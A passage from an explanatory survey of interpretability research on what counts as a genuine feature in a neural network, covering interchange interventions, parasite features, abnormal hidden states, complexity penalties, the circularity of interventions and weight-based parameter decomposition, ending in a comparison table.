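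Both conditions for causal independence have problems. Data-level independence depends on what we expect a competent model to do, which is partly what we are trying to find out. Training text may also link properties that seem unrelated to us. This condition doesn't help with addition, because whether there is a carry directly affects the tens digit. The verdict on addition depends instead on subspace-level independence. The plane is good evidence for that, but only in one layer of one model.

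Sutter and colleagues add that neither condition is strictly necessary, because two directions can interact while another part of the model corrects for the interaction. They also stress that finding a parasite feature doesn't prove that the real feature is absent, so Llama-3.1 may still have a carry variable.

### Hidden states that no input produces

Another way to look for false features is to check whether an intervention puts the network into an abnormal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions can easily do this. Suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

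They prove that copying coordinates between enough pairs of normal states will produce an abnormal state unless the normal states form a box with sides along the axes, meaning that every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others. In language models, they also found abnormal states after DAS interventions, adding the difference between two class averages, and replacing states with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

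An abnormal state can be harmless, for example if it differs from an ordinary one only in the null space. It can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a network chooses class A if the sum of three ReLU neurons is positive. Each class has two inputs. Adding the difference between the class averages to a class B state raises the sum from 0 to 0.5, so the network chooses A, as intended. But the whole 0.5 comes from a neuron that is 0 on all four ordinary inputs. An intervention can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

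Whether an abnormal state matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim, and Grant and colleagues say they have no principled way to classify the harmful cases. They can train maps to keep states closer to normal, but warn that this doesn't guarantee there are no hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from ordinary states can reveal the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushes the model beyond its usual range. Switching them off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

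Across about 1.4 million interventions, two common measures of distance from ordinary states were bad at distinguishing genuine successes from false ones, which depended on a planted pathway. One measure used the nearest ordinary states, and the other used a flat approximation to the states nearby. A useful measure would usually score a false success higher than a genuine one, but when the task was to choose "he" or "she", these measures did so only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The false successes tended to be closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones.

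DAS also tended to find the planted pathways, since gradient descent optimizes for the right output regardless of how the network produces it. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways.

Liu and Chen looked for hidden pathways in unmodified models by limiting every later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on unusual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful interventions on verb agreement relied on it, but only when they barred distributed alignment search (DAS) from the directions that carry the real signal. The check is much less reliable when each neuron stays within its usual range and only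 the combination of values is unusual.

Such checks could miss parasite features entirely. In the thought experiment, the intervention moves "The man" to g = 1 and n = 2, but an ordinary input such as "The women" might produce nearly the same values. Sutter and colleagues make the same point about parasite features in general, noting that the model may often reach the new state, though never from the input in question.

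## Proposals for a definition that is flexible but not empty

A linear map can identify a feature that the network never uses, even when the intervention leaves the network in a state that looks ordinary. Some researchers therefore place few or no restrictions on the form of the map and require more than correct outputs under intervention. A natural requirement is that the feature also work in cases that were not used to find it.

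### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues leave open which translations to allow. They consider allowing only translations that pick out natural parts of a network, or parts that represent something according to an independent theory of representation. Neither restriction follows from an interest in control alone.

They restrict the maps because we want more from an explanation than control. We usually see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after further training, and the task itself is often vague. They think a map that fits would be enough if we cared only about a fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one network at one moment.

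They give the example of a child who can solve hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child does this by computing B1 and B2, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, whatever served as B2 represented sameness only within a limited domain.

We can test a network in the same way. Suppose a map reads B2 from the hidden state. We put two different arrows in the second pair and read B2 without intervening. If B2 is 1, we should expect the network to answer wrongly. The map from the triviality proof can't support such a prediction. The proof extends that map to unlisted hidden states only to keep it invertible, so its reading for a new input means nothing.

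Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used. This is the best evidence for the proposal, because the test requires a feature to fail when the network fails, and a map can't meet that requirement by steering the output.

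Geiger and colleagues also adopt three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The gender neuron in the thought experiment about parasite features seems to fail the second condition. But they judge use by causal role after translation, and they suggest that even the circuit with D1 and D2 meets this condition for B1. The use condition describes what a parasite feature lacks but doesn't give us a new way to detect one.

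The condition about error raises a different problem. Suppose a network matches the equality circuit except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. We would like to say that the network misrepresents them, but another algorithm that includes the mistake fits the network perfectly. To call the network's answer an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm to the more accurate one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may predict new cases better, which would justify the preference.

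Generalisation tests have had mixed results so far. The flexible maps on an untrained model failed when tested on new names, but a parasite feature linking topic to sentiment passed a test on new words. The outcome depends heavily on how much the new cases differ from the old ones, and no rule sets how different they must be. Sutter and colleagues also ask for more attention to robustness and generalisation, and cite Potts (2025) as sharing this concern, but they do not propose a threshold.

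Geiger and colleagues also use generalisation to judge how much an explanation is worth, rather than putting it into their definition. They expect the right limits on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Someone who wants the definition itself to exclude false features would have to settle those limits first.

### Charging for the map's complexity

Another proposal is to allow complicated alignment maps but penalize their complexity. Several checks from the dispute about powerful probes also apply to alignment maps.

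In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that a language model is unlikely to encode. A probe that predicts these labels well must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real concept minus its accuracy on the control task.

An algorithm that the network doesn't use can serve as the control for an alignment map. Sutter and colleagues knew the right algorithm for the task with three pairs of objects. That algorithm beat the wrong one by 25 to 35 points with orthogonal maps but hardly at all with reversible networks. Selectivity therefore favours the orthogonal maps here, and we don't have to assume that features are linear.

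The addition experiment also included something close to a control task. The maps that made the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10 scored at least 96.6 per cent, so a perfect score for the real carry would beat these controls by at most 3.4 points. A researcher who had run these controls first would have had good reason to doubt the carry feature.

The difficulty is finding an algorithm that we know the network doesn't use. When two algorithms are plausible for an ordinary network, neither can serve as the control for the other. The choice of control also affects the result. The algorithm that copied the first object scored about 50 per cent in the equality task, while a wrong algorithm in the three-pair task scored about 75 per cent. An IIA of 90 per cent is about 40 points above the first score but only about 15 above the second.

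We could use an untrained network as the baseline instead. In the largest Pythia model, subtracting this baseline removes nearly all of the eight-layer reversible network's score but leaves most of the orthogonal maps' score. This baseline excludes untrained networks by construction, but it can score trained ones too low. Random weights usually preserve the differences between inputs, and a flexible map can compute almost any variable from those differences. A high score on the untrained network therefore doesn't show that the trained network lacks the variable. We also can't use the baseline to determine which of two algorithms the trained network uses.

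A more ambitious check is description length, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied to probes in 2020. We could add the bits needed to describe an alignment map to the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and prefer the map with the lowest total.

Suppose a simple map takes 50 bits to describe and fails on 16 of 256 interventions, while a complex map takes 200 bits and never fails. The answers are yes or no, so we can correct each mistake by naming the intervention, which takes 8 bits.

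| Interventions tested | Simple map | Complex map |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 + 16 × 8 = 178 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,024, with the same failure rate | 50 + 64 × 10 = 690 bits | 200 bits |

The simple map scores better on 256 interventions but much worse on 1,024, although neither map has changed. With enough data, a map that makes no mistakes will score better than any map that makes some, however complex the error-free map is. Description length weighs accuracy against complexity, but their relative weight depends on how many interventions we happen to test.

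It also depends on the language we use to describe the map. In the two-neuron example, e is more complex to describe than d if we start from s and d, but simpler if we start from s and e.

A length penalty can be small even for the map from the triviality proof. When coordinates from two inputs are combined, that map runs the algorithm to get the answer, then chooses an unused hidden state that leads to it. For a finite task, a short program could do this if it had access to the network and the algorithm. The map is long only if we write it as a table or as the weights of a neural network. A length penalty therefore works only if we also stop the map from running the algorithm.

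The non-linear representation dilemma therefore remains, partly because a fair penalty for an alignment map depends on how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses. If single neurons carry the information, we should penalise even a rotation. If linear subspaces carry it, we should penalise non-linear maps but not rotations. If networks use arbitrary non-linear codes, there is no obvious reason to penalise a non-linear map. We would need to know which hypothesis is true to set the penalty, but experiments with alignment maps are one of our main ways to find out.

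We could avoid the exchange rate by reporting the best score at each level of complexity, as Tiago Pimentel and others proposed for probes in 2020. The resulting curve would show that simpler alignment maps became sufficient as Pythia learned its task, but it wouldn't give a yes or no answer about whether something is a feature. Any penalty for complexity will also do little to exclude parasite features, because the maps that find them are linear and barely more flexible than rotations.

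### Fixing what counts as an intervention

The map from the triviality proof always passes because we choose what "set B1 to 0" means after working out the answer we want. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* shows that the same problem can arise for any causal model.

In the paper's opening dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, that vary together, and Sofia claims that A causes B. She predicts that if he intervenes to set B to 5, A will vary as it did before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5 but also makes A equal 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again until B is 5 and A is undisturbed, and she says her prediction has come true.

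Sofia's prediction could not have failed, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if it leaves A undisturbed, which is what she predicted. If B had caused A instead, Omar could still have searched for an action that fixed B and left A undisturbed, and Sofia would have drawn the same conclusion.

Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise with an interpretation, a rule that assigns to each action the interventions it carries out. A model is valid under an interpretation if, whenever the rule counts action a as intervention d,

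observed distribution under a = distribution the model predicts under d.

Under Sofia's rule, a counts as d exactly when this equation holds. Every model that fits the ordinary data is then valid, and no experiment can refute it.

They prove that we can't avoid this by adopting a few reasonable conditions. Suppose an interpretation satisfies all of these:

- If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
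- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies the model's graph doesn't allow counts as no intervention.

The interpretation is then circular for every action that changes the distribution of the variables. Suppose action a counts as intervention d. Since a creates no forbidden dependencies, some intervention b reproduces its effects in the model by changing enough mechanisms. Action a behaves like b, so it counts as b. It also still counts as d, because considering b as well doesn't change that. But a can't count as two interventions with different effects, so d must predict the effects of a exactly.

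To make refutation possible, we have to give up at least one condition. One option is to drop the condition about matching effects and define interventions as actions that cut the chosen variables off from their causes. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with total cholesterol. In their simplified model, a heart disease score equals twice LDL minus HDL, plus noise. If LDL and HDL vary independently and by the same amount, the ordinary data suggest that the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. But a treatment that raises LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by one unit and the score by 2. Under the stricter rule, this treatment is an intervention on total cholesterol, so it refutes the model. Sofia could have replied that the treatment must also have changed how cholesterol affects the heart.

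We could instead let an action count as several interventions, or count only the simplest action that achieves an intervention. Which action is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a game with three positions on the left and three on the right. On the left, positions 1 and 3 give a reward of +1 and position 2 gives −1. A player who normally picks at random gets +1 in two thirds of the games played on the left, so a simple model predicts the same rate for anyone we send left.

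The same model of the same game can be right or wrong depending on what the simplest way to go left is. If it is to choose among the three positions at random, the model is right. If it is to walk the shortest distance, the player always goes to position 2 and gets −1, so the model is wrong.

This example is a small version of the problem with hidden states. "Go left" leaves the exact position open, just as "set s to 10" leaves the rest of the state open. An alignment map fills in the missing details, and DAS trains the map so that the model's outputs match the algorithm's. DAS is less circular than Sofia because it fixes the map during training and can then fail on new interventions, although failure is less likely when the map is more flexible.

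We could apply the proposal by choosing the features without looking at the effects of interventions. In the verb agreement example, we could vary only the input to find the directions that change with the subject's gender and number. Copying the gender direction while holding the number direction fixed would then leave the verb unchanged, which refutes the claim that gender controls it. This is harder to do for addition, because we can't change whether a sum has a carry without also changing its digits.

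Jørgensen and colleagues warn that when many actions are possible, their stricter interpretations can rule out sensible models. In a neural network, almost any change to the hidden state is possible. Even in the handmade equality network, setting B1 by forcing H1 and H2 to 5 makes the output wrong. If we count every way of setting a feature, few features that summarise several neurons will meet a strict definition.

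### Checking the steps as well as the output

Interchange interventions usually test only the network's final output, so an algorithm can pass even if it contains steps the network doesn't perform, as long as those steps don't affect the algorithm's answer. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, the user Erik and several co-authors compare this test with two others.

One alternative compares the network and the algorithm one step at a time. For each variable, running the next step of the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and then running the next step of the algorithm. This test rejects invented steps, but it can accept an explanation that includes only one of two identical mechanisms. The other alternative, causal scrubbing, changes only the activations that are irrelevant according to an explanation and checks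 that the output stays the same. But it accepts an explanation in which every part simply stores all its inputs, because nothing is irrelevant according to that explanation.

For any two of these tests, each probably accepts some explanations that the other rejects. We could require an explanation to pass all of them, but Erik doubts that this is always wise. A stricter test makes acceptable explanations longer and harder to find, and it is unclear whether it makes them more reliable on new inputs. Testing effects on the final output makes most sense for someone who plans to edit activations, but it is less clear which test suits someone who wants to predict a network's behaviour in new situations.

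None of these tests looks directly at what carries out each step, which is the network's weights.

### Anchoring features in the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should use as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be as simple as possible. These aims favour a short description of the network's mechanisms. The paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, worked on toy models but was hard to scale. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor that needs less compute, followed later in 2025.

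In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small language model. They use "modular" in another sense, to describe a network whose distinct parts do different things on different inputs. They assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise nobody could split it into functional units.

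Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which develops a related method, describes each subcomponent as measuring an input x along the direction v and writing the result along the direction u. A remainder makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

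A separate neural network estimates a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every position in the text. If the researcher multiplies each subcomponent by any number between its g and 1, in any combination, the output should stay almost the same. This means a subcomponent should be partly or completely removable if its g is 0, but has to stay intact if its g is 1.

Nobody can try every combination, so training relies on samples. The stochastic method used random combinations, and the adversarial one also searches for combinations that do the most damage. The full training objective is a weighted sum of five penalties:

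- the change in output under random combinations
- the change in output under damaging combinations
- the total causal importance, so that few subcomponents are active at once
- an extra charge for subcomponents that are important often, which discourages one subcomponent from doing several jobs
- the size of the remainder.

Testing every combination matters because two subcomponents can cancel each other out. If we only removed them together, the output wouldn't change, and we might wrongly conclude that neither does anything. Under the stricter rule, we also remove each one alone, which changes the output, so both count as important.

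This bears on the dispute about the small network with y = 2·h2 + h3, where h1 and h3 both equal x and h2 is always 0. If we split its output weights into 2·h2 and h3, only h3 matters. Wu and colleagues described the same output as a − b + h3, with a = h1 + h2 and b = h1 − h2. Removing a alone changes the output from x to 0, and removing b alone changes it to 2x. All three pieces are therefore important, and a method that wants few important pieces will prefer the first description. (It could also keep all the output weights in one piece, so the rule doesn't settle every detail.)

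Parasite features should face the same obstacle. In the thought experiment, no weight leads out of the gender neuron. A decomposition could still include two subcomponents that link gender to the verb and cancel each other, but both would count as important, so leaving them out would reduce the penalty. In a real model, the gender direction may have outgoing weights because the model uses it to choose "he" or "she". That would justify a subcomponent linking gender to pronouns, but not one linking gender to verbs. This is only an argument, and it assumes that training finds the decomposition with the smallest penalty.

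Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, had some causal importance at each position.

They measured how well the model still predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column of the table gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

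| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random combinations | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents add up to almost the whole model, but the few that count as important on each input don't fully reproduce its behaviour. They do worse under damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a bad combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not at all robust to the longer searches, though they argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. So the rule that excludes cancelling subcomponents holds only roughly in practice.

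The method does better at avoiding arbitrary splits. Sparse autoencoders tend to replace a broad feature with many narrow ones as they get larger. Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each ended up using about 6,500 to 7,000 by the stricter count they applied here. The number that transcoders used, by contrast, grew roughly in line with their size. (Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation.)

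The rule about combinations explains the difference. Suppose a mechanism works in a plane and needs two subcomponents. We could replace them with many narrow ones, each for a different direction in the plane, and mark only one as important at a time. But the researcher can switch the others back on, and the sum of their contributions would then be too large and point the wrong way. Circular features lie in a plane, so the rule may also help with sparse autoencoders' tendency to cut a circle into many small pieces.

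Subcomponents don't have to follow the network's architecture either. In the model's second layer, each subcomponent that determines where the model attends spanned more than one attention head. One pair directed attention to recent words across several heads. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which they describe as a proof of concept.

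Comparisons with other methods are less clear. With each method's usual training objective, the decomposition predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This lead disappeared when the methods shared objectives, although the decomposition was less sensitive to the choice of objective.

Basing features on the weights still requires someone to decide how heavily to weight each of the five penalties, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their choices are the best. The preference for sparse use also gives little guidance about mechanisms that a network uses all the time. For example, both halves of the pair that directs attention to recent words were important at more than 96 per cent of positions.

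A decomposition also does not identify an algorithm. It could show which weight subcomponents a model uses to add two numbers, but a researcher would still have to show that some of them compute a carry. Each subcomponent reads a weighted sum, so a non-linearly encoded variable would have to appear in how several of them work together. For now, this approach is the most direct answer to parasite features, but the evidence comes mainly from toy models and one small language model.

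### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions and proposals to the same six cases. "Yes" means an example of this kind can qualify, not that every example does. "Undecided" means no source settles the matter. The column for untrained networks shows whether features can qualify in a network with random weights. In the row on symmetries, we assume that we already know the true factors.

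Every entry in the row on fixed interventions is undecided because Jørgensen and colleagues don't say which operations on a hidden state should count. Even single neurons, which pass if we may overwrite them, can fail if we may change only the input, as U and V do in the tilted network.

| Definition or proposal | Single neuron | Rotated direction | Circular feature | Non-linear recoding | Untrained network | Parasite feature |
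|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms that can change one at a time | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intervention algebra | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetries that each change one part | yes | yes | yes, as one part | no | undecided | no |
| Linear subspaces | yes | yes | yes, as a plane | no | yes | yes |
| Any invertible map that matches an algorithm | yes | yes | yes | yes | no, if it fails the task, though its IIA can be perfect | yes |
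| Generalisation to new cases | yes | yes | yes | yes | undecided, with mixed results | yes |
| Charge for complexity | yes | yes | yes | undecided | no, with an untrained baseline | yes, unless a control task exposes it |
| Interventions fixed in advance | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Parameter decomposition | yes | yes | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided, though the objective counts against it |
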